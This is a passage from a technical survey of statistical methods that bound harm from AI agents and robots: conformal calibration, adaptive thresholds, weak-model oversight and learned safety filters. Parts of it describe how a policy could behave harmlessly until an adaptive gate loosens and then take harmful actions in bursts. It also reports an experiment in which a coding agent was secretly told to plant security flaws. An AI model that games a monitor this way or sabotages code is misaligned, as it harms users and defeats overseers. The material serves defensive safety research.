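The same paper shows how to bound the harm rate among the actions a gate executes, which the ordinary conformal bound does not do. It assigns a loss of 1 to a harmful executed action, 0 to a harmless executed action and α to a stopped action. The average loss is at most α exactly when the harm rate among executed actions is at most α.

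Almeida and colleagues tested the method on bank fraud data, with a 5% limit on false alarms and 95% confidence. They calibrated on two groups of clients and tested on a third, repeating the calibration on 1,000 subsamples. Without weights, the 95th percentile of the false-alarm rate was about 10% for the clients with the highest credit-risk score. With weights estimated from unlabelled data, it stayed within the limit in all groups but one, where it was about 0.25 percentage points over. An alternative that discards old examples at random to imitate the new distribution also controlled false alarms, but it missed more fraud because it kept less data. In a test on images, weighting met the target for only two of six image types, apparently because the relation between images and labels had changed too.

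Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable algorithm selection for machine learning-guided design*, also use a model's predictions on new, unlabelled examples. Applied to harm, their method estimates the new policy's violation rate as the average learned cost of its own actions plus a correction, which is the weighted average of label minus learned cost on the old data. If the new actions have an average learned cost of 2%, but the model underestimates harm by three percentage points on the reweighted old data, the estimate is 5%. The test remains valid even if the cost model is inaccurate, though an accurate model makes the correction less noisy. They compute a p-value for each algorithm in a fixed set of candidates and apply a Bonferroni adjustment. The guarantee is exact for finite samples if the likelihood ratios are known. When a candidate moves too far from the old data, the effective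 sample size shrinks and the method tends to reject the candidate, even if it is safe.

Both methods assume that the labelled data are independent draws from one distribution, which is no longer true after several rounds of updates.

### Sinkhorn weights for a sequence of policies

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for repeatedly updated policies. In each round, the algorithm trains a policy on half of the accumulated data and creates a finite set of candidates by varying one setting, such as how readily the policy declines to answer. It uses the other half to estimate each candidate's risk, then deploys one candidate and collects new examples for the next round.

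The estimate uses the permutation weights described earlier, which give each example's probability of being the newest across all possible orders. Computing the weights exactly would require retraining the policies for every order, so Guo and colleagues keep the trained policies fixed and rearrange only the examples. There are still too many orders to enumerate, and they use Sinkhorn scaling for this reason.

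The method starts with a table with a row for each policy and a column for each example. Each entry is the probability that the policy gives to that example's action. The method rescales every row to add up to 1, then every column, and repeats until the rows and columns all add up to 1. They must do so because each policy produced one example and each example came from one policy. The last row then contains the weights for the candidate policy.

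The medical assistant gives a two-example illustration, with one dose recommendation and one referral:

| Policy | Dose: before scaling | Dose: after scaling | Referral: before scaling | Referral: after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| New | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

The exact probability that the dose recommendation is the newer reply is 90%, so the scaled value of 75% is a crude approximation. The error was much smaller in larger samples. With 70 and 80 examples from a breast cancer dataset, the total variation distance between the Sinkhorn weights and the exact weights for fixed policies was about 0.001. The estimated rate of missed cancers changed by about 0.2 percentage points, for example from 2.4% to 2.6%. In a five-round test with ten examples per round, Guo and colleagues computed the weights with the policies retrained for different data orders,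 and the distance was 0.0013. These are small problems with two possible actions, so they are weak evidence about language models.

Guo and colleagues also prove that their upper bound on the estimator's variance is no larger than the corresponding bound for ordinary likelihood ratios. This result compares two upper bounds, so it doesn't prove that the variance itself is smaller. The proof also assumes that scaling doesn't widen the relative range of the weights, which held in 97.2% of their checks on the breast cancer task. In that experiment, the variance and bias were lower than with ordinary ratios.

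### A margin for the largest underestimate

Let Rⱼ be the true risk of candidate j and R̂ⱼ its estimate, which counts the next example as the worst possible loss. A candidate is dangerous when its estimate is too low, so the algorithm needs a margin that covers the largest underestimate among all the candidates:

$$T=\max_j\,(R_j-\hat R_j).$$

Suppose q is a number that T exceeds with probability at most δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate's true risk is at most R̂ⱼ + q, so all candidates with R̂ⱼ + q ≤ α are safe, however the developer chooses among them.

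The true risks are unknown, so the algorithm has to estimate q. Guo and colleagues use a Gaussian multiplier bootstrap, which leaves the examples in place and perturbs their contributions to the estimate. An ordinary bootstrap would resample the examples, disrupting the sequence in which earlier examples shaped later policies.

1. For each example i and candidate j, compute the contribution φᵢⱼ = pᵢⱼ(Lᵢ − R̂ⱼ), where pᵢⱼ is the example's weight and Lᵢ its loss.
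2. Draw a random number ζᵢ for each example from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Use the same number for all candidates.
3. Add up ζᵢφᵢⱼ over the examples for each candidate, and record the largest sum.
4. Repeat the draw many times, and set the margin q* to the value that the largest sum exceeds in a fraction δ of the repetitions.

Sharing the random numbers preserves the correlation between candidates. Suppose twenty candidates have normally distributed errors of equal size and δ is 10%. The margin has to be about 2.56 standard errors if the errors are independent, but 1.28 is enough if the candidates are nearly identical. A Bonferroni correction would use 2.58 in both cases.

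A candidate passes if R̂ⱼ + q* ≤ α, and the algorithm picks one of the passing candidates by a rule fixed in advance. If none passes, it deploys a fallback policy whose risk is known to be at most α. The fallback also collects the next batch of data, so learning can continue. HC-RLHF similarly lets the developer keep the old model when a new one fails its test.

### An asymptotic guarantee

The probability of deploying a policy with a risk above α approaches a value of at most δ as the amount of data grows. The theorem gives no bound for a particular sample size. It assumes that:

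- contexts are independent draws from one distribution, and the distribution of losses for a given context and action never changes;
- losses are bounded, and the set of actions is finite;
- the set of candidates is finite and fixed;
- every past policy and every candidate gives each action a probability of at least some ε > 0;
- the past policies settle down, so that their average squared distance from a fixed reference policy shrinks to zero, and each differs from that reference through a fixed, finite set of features;
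- no candidate's estimation error has zero variance in the limit;
- the fallback policy is safe.

The condition on action probabilities suits a choice between six investments but is unrealistic for free text, because a language model has an enormous number of possible replies and ε can't exceed 1 divided by that number. The condition that policies settle down excludes cases where a developer keeps optimizing hard in every round, when a guarantee would be most useful.

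The guarantee is asymptotic, so it can fail when the sample is small. Suppose there is one candidate, the policy has never changed, and none of 100 labelled actions is harmful. With δ = 1%, the estimate plus the bootstrap margin is about 3.3%. If the tolerance is also 3.3%, a policy with a true violation rate of 3.5% is unsafe, but it produces 100 harmless actions 2.8% of the time. The method would therefore pass it almost three times as often as δ allows. The bootstrap treats errors as normally distributed, which is a poor approximation when harm is rare and the sample is small. Guo and colleagues warn against reading the result as an unconditional guarantee for finite samples.

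The guarantee also applies only to each round separately. With δ = 10%, a developer who runs 50 rounds may deploy an unsafe policy in about five of them. To keep the total failure probability across all 50 rounds at 10%, the developer would need δ = 0.2% per round, and the normal approximation is less reliable that far into the tail.

### Four experiments

Guo and colleagues tested the method on four tasks:

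| Task | Risk | α | δ | Runs | Policy shift | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer diagnosis | Missed cancers | 4% | 10% | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| Stock investment | Choosing the worst of six assets | 10% | 10% | 500 | Yes | Yes |
| SafetyBench | Wrong answers among those given | 10% | 20% | 200 | Yes | No |
| Medical question answering | False claims among those kept | Several | 20% | 1,000 | No | No |

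In the breast cancer task, a neural network classifies tumours, and the adjustable setting controls how readily it reports cancer. Each run began with 50 examples and added 20 per round, half of them for calibration. A version of the method that controls risk only in expectation kept the rate of missed cancers below 4% from the start. The version with ordinary likelihood ratios needed much more data to reach that level. The high-probability version had the lowest rate of missed cancers but was somewhat less accurate.

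The stock task began with 300 examples and added 50 per round. The task's risk can rise or fall as the setting changes, so a method for monotone losses isn't enough. The high-probability method chose the worst asset less often than the baselines and earned a similar income. In both tasks, at least 90% of runs stayed within the tolerance, as required. One baseline used the selection rule from conformal policy control without the cap that mixes the safe and optimized policies, so the comparison doesn't cover the full method of Prinster and colleagues.

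The medical task uses the same kind of claim filter as the previous section's false-claims experiment. Neither the data nor the model changes, so the task tests only the bootstrap margin. Each of 1,000 random splits had 3,363 answers for calibration and 1,442 for testing. The search rule of Prinster and colleagues kept more true claims, but it didn't keep the false-claim rate within the tolerance in the required 80% of splits, which is consistent with its guarantee about the average. Learn then Test and the bootstrap method both met the requirement. Of the two, the bootstrap method kept more true claims.

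Bounds that don't rely on a normal approximation can be very cautious. Guo and colleagues compared their method with Learn then Test and with a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality. Both alternatives stayed within the tolerance in nearly 100% of runs even at δ = 40%, where 60% would have been enough. With 41 candidates, δ = 20% and an effective sample of 500, the Hoeffding bound adds 7.3 percentage points to every risk estimate, while a normal approximation adds at most about 2.5 points for candidates with an estimated risk of 5%. The caution reduces usefulness, but the Hoeffding bound holds even for small samples when the examples are independent and the weights are known.

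Guo and colleagues fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on part of SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety, and saved eleven checkpoints, including the original model. A gate predicted whether each proposed answer was correct, and the system declined to answer if the gate's score was too low. The checkpoints formed a fixed sequence, and the calibration results never influenced training, so the experiment tests policy shift without feedback. It also counts wrong answers to safety questions, which aren't harmful actions in themselves.

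The high-probability method kept the error rate below 10% in at least the required 80% of runs at every checkpoint, but it gave fewer correct answers than the baselines. Guo and colleagues counted a system that declined every question as meeting the limit. They also measured success at each checkpoint separately. If failures at the eleven checkpoints were independent and each had the maximum allowed probability (δ = 20%), about 91% of runs would fail at least once.

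Learn then Test, applied here without weights, stayed within the limit when it started with 512 or 1,024 labelled answers from the original model. When it started with 4,096, its error rate rose above 10% at the later checkpoints, and too few runs met the limit. Each checkpoint, including the original model, then added 129 labelled answers. At the last checkpoint, the original model's answers made up 36% of the calibration data in the smallest setting and 78% in the largest. The larger sample narrowed the margin for sampling error, but the estimate mostly reflected the original model.

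## Thresholds that adapt while the agent acts

The methods so far choose a threshold or a policy before deployment or between rounds of training, and most assume that the distribution of contexts stays the same. A developer can instead adjust the threshold after every action, tightening it when harm occurs and loosening it slightly when none does. This bounds average harm for any sequence of events, even if the developer has optimized the policy against the gate or attackers react to it. But the bound covers only the long-run average, and the threshold doesn't tighten until after harm occurs.

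### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021) developed this idea for forecasting in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*. At each step t, a system predicts a range for some quantity, such as tomorrow's volatility of a stock, and makes an error if the true value falls outside the range. The range comes from the usual conformal calculation on past data, but with a working tolerance aₜ in place of the target α. Once the true value is known, the method updates the working tolerance:

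$$a_{t+1}=a_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\mathrm{err}_t),$$

where err is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With a target of 5% and η = 0.005, each correct prediction raises the working tolerance by 0.00025 and each error lowers it by 0.00475, which is 19 times as much.

Adding up the first T updates and rearranging gives

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t=\alpha+\frac{a_1-a_{T+1}}{\eta\,T}.$$

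This is plain arithmetic and involves no probability. The average error rate can differ from the target only as far as the working tolerance has moved, and it can't move far. Below 0, the range includes every possible value, so an error is impossible and the next update raises the tolerance. Above 1, the range is empty, so an error is certain and the next update lowers it. The tolerance therefore stays between −η and 1 + η, and

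$$\Big|\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathrm{err}_t-\alpha\Big|\le\frac{\max(a_1,\,1-a_1)+\eta}{\eta\,T}.$$

Gibbs and Candès start the working tolerance at the target. With a target of 5% and a step of 0.005, the right-hand side is 191/T, so the average is within 1.9 percentage points of the target after 10,000 steps, but only within 19 points after 1,000.

Most of this slack is below the target error rate. The error rate exceeds the target only if the working tolerance ends below its starting value. The tolerance can fall by at most 0.055, so the number of errors never exceeds 5% of the steps by more than 11. After 1,000 steps, this allows at most 61 errors, or 6.1%.

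A larger step tightens the bound but can make the predictions useless. With η = 1, one error moves the working tolerance from 0.05 to −0.90, and the next 18 ranges include every possible value. Gibbs and Candès used η = 0.005 in their tests on daily stock prices, with a target error rate of 10%. The predicted ranges for the mortgage company Fannie Mae failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis when the tolerance was fixed. When it adapted, the error rate over 500-day windows varied no more than random errors at a 10% rate would. The adaptive method performed well on all 12 stocks in the tests.

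### Conformal Decision Theory and the "eventually safe" condition

Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, apply the same update to decisions. For a gate, the threshold itself moves:

$$\lambda_{t+1}=\lambda_t+\eta\,(\alpha-\ell_t),$$

where ℓₜ is the loss from step t, between 0 and 1. An empty prediction range forces an error, but a gate that lets everything through does not force harm, so λ can keep rising while the agent behaves well. This removes the lower bound on the average loss. The upper bound survives if λ can't fall without limit, which requires that a strict enough gate really does prevent harm.

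Lekeufack and colleagues call this condition "eventually safe". It holds if there are a threshold λ_safe, a loss level no higher than α, and a number of steps K with the following property: whenever λ stays at or below λ_safe for K steps in a row, the average loss over those steps is at most that level, whatever else happens. Provided the starting threshold is no more than η below λ_safe, they prove that

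$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t\ \le\ \alpha+\frac{(\lambda_1-\lambda_{\text{safe}})/\eta+K}{T}\qquad\text{for every } T\ge K .$$

The proof shows that λ never falls below λ_safe − Kη. Each update moves λ by at most η, so λ could fall that low only after K steps in the safe region. But the average loss over those K steps is at most α, so the updates can't have lowered λ overall. Summing the updates as before then gives the bound.

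If stopping an action is always harmless, the condition holds with K = 1. Suppose learned costs lie between 0 and 1, so that a gate at λ = 0 stops every action. If the developer starts at λ = 0.4 with a step of 0.005, the bound allows at most 81 harmful actions beyond 5% of the total.

Stopping is not always harmless, though. A car can't brake instantly, and an agent that halts halfway through changing a database may leave it corrupted. A K greater than 1 allows time to brake, but the condition still requires some cautious behaviour that works in every situation. The developer has to use knowledge of the system to establish that such behaviour exists, because the calibration procedure can't create it.

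In a simulation by Lekeufack and colleagues, a robot crossed a busy plaza among pedestrians recorded on video. The update adjusted how strongly the robot's planner avoided them, to keep its average distance from the nearest person at two metres or more. With the three larger step sizes tested, the robot reached its goal in 16 to 17 seconds without a collision. With the smallest, it collided with someone even though its average distance was 3.3 metres, well above the target. Another planner used adaptive conformal inference to draw regions around the pedestrians' predicted positions. The regions sometimes grew so large that the robot had no path left and stood still, and pedestrians then ran into it.

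*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (Huang, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) relies on the same condition, but its loss is an error in predicting the surroundings rather than a collision. Its policies are eventually safe if a robot that makes many prediction errors can reach a situation where prediction is easier, for example by slowing down.

In a simulated highway test, each drive lasted up to 40 seconds and ended early after a collision. One policy switched to cautious driving whenever the predicted distance to other cars, adjusted for recent errors, became too small. A second policy received the same error measure as an input and learned to use it through reinforcement learning. At the training speeds of 20 to 30 metres per second, drives lasted 38.7 seconds on average with the switching rule and 32.2 with the learned policy. When the allowed speed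 rose to 50 metres per second, the averages were 34.9 and 20.1 seconds. The switching policy also drove more slowly, at about 25 metres per second compared with 34 for the learned policy. Training rewarded speed and penalized collisions, but the learned policy did not slow down enough when predictions became unreliable.

### Bursts of harm within the average

A bound on the average does not limit when harm occurs. Suppose the gate described above has a starting threshold of 0.4, a tolerance of 5% and a step of 0.005. The policy's ordinary actions are harmless and have learned costs below 0.4, but it can also take a harmful action with a learned cost of 0.5.

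1. For 2,000 steps, the policy takes only ordinary actions. Each raises λ by 0.00025, so λ climbs to 0.9.
2. The policy then takes the harmful action at every step. Each one lowers λ by 0.00475, so the gate lets through 85 harmful actions in a row before λ falls below 0.5.
3. The policy goes back to ordinary actions. After 1,615 of them, λ is at 0.9 again and the next 85 harmful actions follow.

At the end of the first burst, 85 of 2,085 actions have been harmful, or 4.1%. Each later cycle adds 85 harmful actions in 1,700, which is exactly 5%. The average never exceeds the tolerance, so the bound holds. But just before the first burst, the next action is certain to be harmful even though all 2,000 actions so far have been harmless.

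The same pattern can arise without a scheming policy, for instance if attackers send an email agent harmless messages for months and then all attack at once. Training could also produce it if the harmful action earns a high reward and training includes the gate, because the policy then gains by behaving well until the gate is loose.

The developer can shorten the bursts by capping λ. A cap never makes the threshold higher than the update would, so the upper bound on average harm still holds. In the example, a cap of 0.6 reduces the burst from 85 harmful actions to 22. A cap also limits the number of harmful actions in any period of W steps, not just from the start, to

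$$\alpha W+\frac{\lambda_{\max}-\lambda_{\text{safe}}}{\eta}+K .$$

Huang, Sharma and colleagues prove a bound of this form for prediction errors. A larger step also shortens runs of harmful actions. With η = 0.1 and no cap, the policy could take only five harmful actions in a row, but it could do so every 100 steps.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, show that a burst of harm can also occur at the start. In their example, the agent takes a harmful action at every step until caution has risen enough to make a safe action more attractive. If caution must rise by 1, the tolerance is 5% and the step size is 0.005, the agent does harm 211 times in a row. With a step size of 0.3, it does so four times.

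The guarantee is thus weaker than the one for a fixed threshold and exchangeable data, which limits the probability of harm at the next step. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) also calls it weaker for this reason. The guarantee also treats every harmful action alike, so emptying a bank account counts the same as sending a rude reply. Overman and Bayati say that their method, which uses this update, is poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes. Tightening the threshold after a harmful event is too late if even one such event is unacceptable.

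### Late and inaccurate harm labels

The update also needs a harm label for each executed action. Forecasting is an easy case because a prediction of tomorrow's stock price can be checked tomorrow, but a false medical claim may go unnoticed for months.

Overman and Bayati extend the bound to labels that arrive late. If every label arrives within D steps, the bound on the number of harmful actions rises by at most D. An agent that takes 1,000 actions a day and receives its labels a week later has D = 7,000. Over 100,000 actions, the bound on the average rises by seven percentage points.

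The analysis also covers inaccurate labels. Label errors that average zero given everything that came before add a term to the bound that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of steps, but consistent errors add a term that never disappears. If the labels miss half of all harmful actions, the update can hold the labelled rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. An optimized policy tends toward harms that labellers overlook, as in the experiments on fresh testing. Each of these harms is labelled "safe", so the adaptive threshold rises in response.

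### Alarms for a change in behaviour

A conformal martingale is a running test for a change in the data, and it can work without harm labels. *WATCH* (2025) describes the standard version as a series of bets. For each new action, the developer computes a p-value, which is roughly the share of actions so far with a learned cost at least as high. If the actions are exchangeable, the p-values behave like independent random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. As in the betting test that Almeida and colleagues used for weighted data, a gambler starts with one unit of money, but here the bet is that small p-values will be too common. One suitable bet multiplies the gambler's money by

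$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt p}$$

at each step. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5 and one of 0.81 multiplies it by 0.56. For evenly spread p-values, the average factor is 1, so the game is fair.

Ville's inequality, which underlies that earlier test, limits the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches a given level in a fair game. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that an alarm set at 100 units therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however long the stream runs.

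A gambler who bets on thousands of ordinary actions usually loses almost everything and can't react to a later change. The software in that paper includes a version that restarts the betting while preserving the limit on false alarms. One simple way to do this is to divide the initial unit among 10,000 accounts, each starting to bet at a different step. In the burst example, the harmful actions have higher learned costs than any of the 2,000 actions before them, so their p-values are tiny. The accounts' combined total then passes 100 units after at most six harmful actions, whereas the adaptive threshold alone lets through 85.

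Because the alarm detects change rather than harm, a harmless policy update can trigger it, and harmful actions with ordinary learned costs may never do so. The developer also has to decide how to respond to an alarm, such as by halting the agent or recalibrating. Resetting λ to a strict value is compatible with the bound on average harm, for the same reason that a cap is.

### Calibrated conservatism with weak overseers

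Overman and Bayati use the adaptive update to restrain a capable agent with weaker models. The agent proposes several actions and gives each one a utility U. One of the proposals is a cautious baseline, such as doing nothing, which the method assumes to be harmless. Overseer models score every proposal, and the penalty Δ for an action adds up how far each overseer's score differs from its score for the baseline. The system executes the action with the highest value of

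$$U(a)-w\,\Delta(a),$$

where the weight w rises after harm and falls otherwise. (A higher w means more caution, the opposite of λ.)

This system is eventually safe if every harmful action has a positive penalty, because a large enough w gives the baseline a higher penalized utility than any of them. The required w depends on how well the overseers distinguish harmful actions from the baseline. If a harmful action's utility is at most 1 higher and its penalty is at least 0.1, a weight of 10 is enough. Starting from w = 0 with a step of 0.3, the bound allows about 34 harmful actions beyond the tolerance. If the penalty can be as low as 0.01, the bound allows about 334. The guarantee fails if the policy finds harmful actions that the overseers score exactly like the baseline.

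Their main experiment used 300 software bugs from a public benchmark, SWE-bench Lite. An agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote three patches for each bug, with different amounts of effort. With 50% probability, the experimenters secretly told it to put a security flaw in the most thorough patch. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reviewed each patch in ten separate calls, with four random files from the project as background for each call. The least thorough patch served as the baseline and never contained a planted flaw.

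For comparison, the last column of the table gives the expected result without overseers. It assumes a random choice between the most thorough patch and the baseline, with the odds set to deploy the same share of flawed patches.

| Tolerance | Flawed patches deployed | Bugs fixed | Bugs fixed by random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.3% | 13.0% | 12.4% |
| 5% | 5.0% | 14.3% | 13.5% |
| 10% | 9.7% | 15.3% | 15.0% |
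| 20% | 17.0% | 17.7% | 17.3% |
| 25% | 21.0% | 19.7% | 18.5% |

Always using the baseline fixed 12.0% of the bugs, and always using the most thorough patch fixed 29.0% but deployed a flawed patch 55.0% of the time. The rate of flawed patches stayed close to the tolerance, as the update should ensure when every label is correct and immediate. But choosing patches with the overseers fixed only 0.3 to 1.2 percentage points more of the bugs than choosing at random, or about one to four bugs. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence for the update than for oversight by weak models.

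The update also handled a sudden change in the share of sabotaged patches, which Overman and Bayati raised from 20% to 80% after 100 bugs and lowered again after 200. With a 5% tolerance, the rates of deployed flaws in the three periods were 6.7%, 6.1% and 3.8%. Under a rival method, which refitted a voting threshold to the whole history, the rate rose to 18.2% in the middle period.

In a second experiment, agents played 100 steps of a text adventure with ethical choices. Tolerances of 5%, 10% and 15% led to violation rates of 6.2%, 10.9% and 12.7%, compared with 21.5% without control. At the loosest tolerance, the average reward was about the same as without control. The violation rates depend on what a language model labeled as a violation.

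In both experiments, the labels came immediately. In the software test, the experimenters knew which patches they had asked the agent to sabotage. A company that deploys a coding agent usually learns of a security flaw much later, if at all.

### Learned safety filters

A similar problem arises in robotics. A safety filter checks each action that a robot's main policy proposes and switches to a backup policy if the action looks dangerous. *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) introduces ACoFi, which adds an adaptive margin to such a filter.

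ACoFi relies on a learned safety value, which estimates how close the robot will come to failure if the safest available policy takes over. A negative value means the model predicts failure. Before each action, the filter predicts the resulting value. After the action, it evaluates the new situation with the same model and records how much the prediction overestimated the value. Adaptive conformal inference turns these overestimates into a margin, and the backup policy takes over whenever the predicted value minus the margin is too low.

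No step in this loop checks for actual harm. If the model wrongly rates a type of collision as safe, it can do so both before and after the action, and the filter records no error. The guarantee therefore limits how often the main policy's actions lead to a low learned value, but not how often they lead to harm. Huriot and colleagues say explicitly that they don't certify the backup policy either.

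The guarantee is also slightly weaker than they state. It limits the main policy's bad steps to a fraction α of all steps in the long run, but they conclude that at least 1 − α of the main policy's own steps are good. If α is 20% and the main policy acts in half the steps, up to 40% of its steps could be bad.

The first test of ACoFi used a simulated car that had to avoid two obstacles, with α = 20% and 16 runs per condition. The table gives the average number of steps, out of about 600 per run, in which the learned value was below the limit.

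| Condition | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same dynamics as in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random changes to speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random changes to steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Random changes to both | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The car reached its goal every time. In a harder task with camera images and movable obstacles, the number of low-value steps per 1,000-step run fell from 140.1 with a fixed threshold to 36.0 with ACoFi at α = 20%. Both filters sharply reduced the number of goals the robot reached per run, from 5.92 without a filter to 1.16 with the fixed threshold and 1.20 with ACoFi. The learned value also defined which steps counted as unsafe, so these results don't show how many collisions ACoFi prevented.

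*Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) instead defines harm with a known formula based on the robot's position and surroundings. The uncertain part is how the robot will move when its mass, friction or other hidden properties change, so the system infers these properties from recent movements. The shield then samples several actions from the policy, predicts where each would lead, and subtracts a margin, set by adaptive conformal prediction, from each action's safety score. It executes one of the actions with the best scores, or the least dangerous one if none passes the safety check.

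Their theorem bounds the long-run rate of unsafe steps by

$$\delta+\bar\varepsilon\,(1-\delta),$$

where δ is the failure probability of the predictions and ε̄ accounts for situations in which no safe action is available. They set δ to 2% in the experiments. If ε̄ were 10%, the bound would be 11.8%, and the theorem itself puts no limit on ε̄ below 100%. The proof also assumes that the margin covers the prediction error with probability at least 98% at each step. Adaptive conformal inference ensures only the right average over time, so the theorem assumes more than the method provides.

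Kwon and colleagues tested two simulated robots on four tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. In addition to using the shield, they trained the policies to avoid risky regions. At test time, they moved the hidden properties outside the training range and added obstacles. The combined method balanced reward and safety well across the tasks, while some competing methods kept violations low only by giving up reward, even though the competing methods received the true hidden properties as inputs. The shield's full check ran in 7% to 29% of steps and, together with the new training objective, increased running time by about 5% to 45%. Each method had only three training runs per task, so small differences between methods are uncertain.

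### What the filter can't distinguish

Adapting the threshold doesn't help if the filter lacks the information to recognize danger. Many robots plan with a latent, a list of numbers that a neural network produces by compressing camera images and sensor readings. If a safe situation and a dangerous one have nearly the same latent, the filter must allow both or refuse both, wherever the threshold is.

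In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) group similar latents and actions into cells and define the overlap as the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one dangerous action. To refuse every dangerous action in the data, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also refuse at least that share of safe actions.

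One experiment compared three filters in a simulated maze, where a ball had to avoid the walls and a block that was visible only in the camera images. The first filter used the planner's own latent, the second used a latent trained for both planning and safety, and the third had a separate network trained only on safety labels. All three had a fixed conformal threshold meant to accept at most 2% of dangerous actions.

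| | Planner's latent | Jointly trained latent | Separate safety latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | 96–97% | 94–96% | 44–46% |
| Dangerous actions accepted | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Dangers from the block accepted | 15.3% | 11.6% | 2.9% |
| Safe actions refused | 30.2% | 31.8% | 16.1% |
| Goals reached | 39% | 32% | 72% |

The conformal bound held equally well for all three designs, within sampling error, but the first two filters were much less useful. They also accepted many of the actions that were dangerous because of the block. The overall rate did not show this because most dangerous actions involved the walls. In another test, Mootz and colleagues moved only the block, so that the same action was dangerous in one scene and safe in the other. The filter on the planner's latent never distinguished the two scenes, while the filter on the separate latent distinguished them in 86% of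 600 pairs.

An adaptive threshold could respond to the missed collisions only by blocking more actions of every kind. Mootz and colleagues calibrated the fixed threshold on random actions, so its bound doesn't cover actions that a planner chooses. With the separate latent, 7% of episodes under the planner still ended in a collision, down from 48% without a filter.

### Training the policy and the threshold together

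In the systems above, the threshold adapts to an already trained policy. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025) update the threshold and the policy together in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*. Their policy manages a cheap language model and an expensive one that answer a question together. In each of up to four rounds, it can accept either model's answer or ask for another round.

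The policy assigns each option a probability, and the system follows every option whose probability is at or above a cutoff, so it can return several answers. If at least one sequence of choices would have produced the correct answer, the returned set must contain that answer with probability at least 1 − α. Training minimizes the cost of using the models subject to this constraint.

Each round of training updates the policy to lower the cost, with a limit on how far the policy may move, and adjusts the cutoff. The cutoff should fall after a missed answer so that the system keeps more options, but the update formula in the paper has the opposite sign, which would drop options after a miss. The adjustments shrink during training so that the cutoff can converge. If the policy also converges and the questions are drawn independently from one distribution, the error rate approaches α.

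Optimization may not settle in a finite training run, so Si and colleagues don't rely on the adaptive cutoff for the final guarantee. They freeze the trained policy and choose the last cutoff by ordinary conformal calibration on held-out questions. The guarantee therefore comes from fresh data, as it does in tests of a finished policy. The adaptive cutoff mainly helps training find a policy that will work well after calibration.

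On two question-answering benchmarks, with error tolerances of 10% and 20%, the method met the reliability target and cost up to 30% less than other cost-saving approaches. These results don't carry over directly to harm, because executing more actions can't undo a harmful one, whereas adding answers to a set can only make it more likely to contain the correct one.

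## Bounding how much each policy update can change

An adaptive threshold tightens only after harm has occurred. A developer who knows how strongly the environment can react to a policy update could instead add a safety margin before deploying the update.

Reweighting can't supply this margin. The weights that Prinster and colleagues use are correct only if people respond to a given action as they did before. That condition fails when loan applicants learn a bank's new approval rule and rewrite their applications. Reweighting also fails when one fixed driving plan replaces another in a car, because the old policy never took the new actions. Certifying such actions requires a further assumption. The methods below assume that a small change in the policy causes only a small change in the response.

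### The safety radius of a car

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) considers a car that must avoid a pedestrian. A fixed model predicts the pedestrian's path, and the prediction error is the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions during the episode. If this error is at most r, the safety radius, the car can avoid a collision by staying at least r plus the required gap from the predicted position.

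The radius and the pedestrian's behaviour depend on each other. A large radius forces the car into a wide detour, while a smaller one lets it pass closer or faster. But the pedestrian may then hurry or step aside, so the prediction errors used to justify the smaller radius no longer apply. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues therefore change the plan in rounds, starting with a radius large enough that the first plan is known to be safe.

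1. The car drives the current plan n times, and the developer records the pedestrians' paths.
2. From these paths the developer calibrates a radius q that is valid for the current plan.
3. The developer adds a margin M, the most that the next change of plan could increase the prediction error.
4. The planner computes a new plan for the radius q + M, and the loop starts again.

The calibration gives a high-probability guarantee, so it uses a stricter working level than α:

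$$\bar\alpha=\alpha-\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

With α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and n = 500, the working level is about 0.045, and q is the 478th smallest of the 500 errors. With probability at least 95% over calibration sets, this q covers at least 90% of future pedestrians under the current plan. The formula requires at least 150 paths per round for a tolerance of 10% and about 15,000 for 1%. An exact binomial calculation would require only 299 for 1%, so much of the larger requirement comes from the looseness of the inequality.

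Suppose q is 0.8 m, the next plan differs from the current one by at most 0.1 in any control input, and the pedestrian's path moves by at most 2 m per unit of that difference. Then M is 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 m, and the new radius is 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 m. This radius is large enough because a pedestrian with the same intentions would follow paths at most 0.2 m apart under the two plans. Anyone who stays within 0.8 m of the prediction under the old plan therefore stays within 1.0 m of it under the new one.

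### Where the sensitivity comes from

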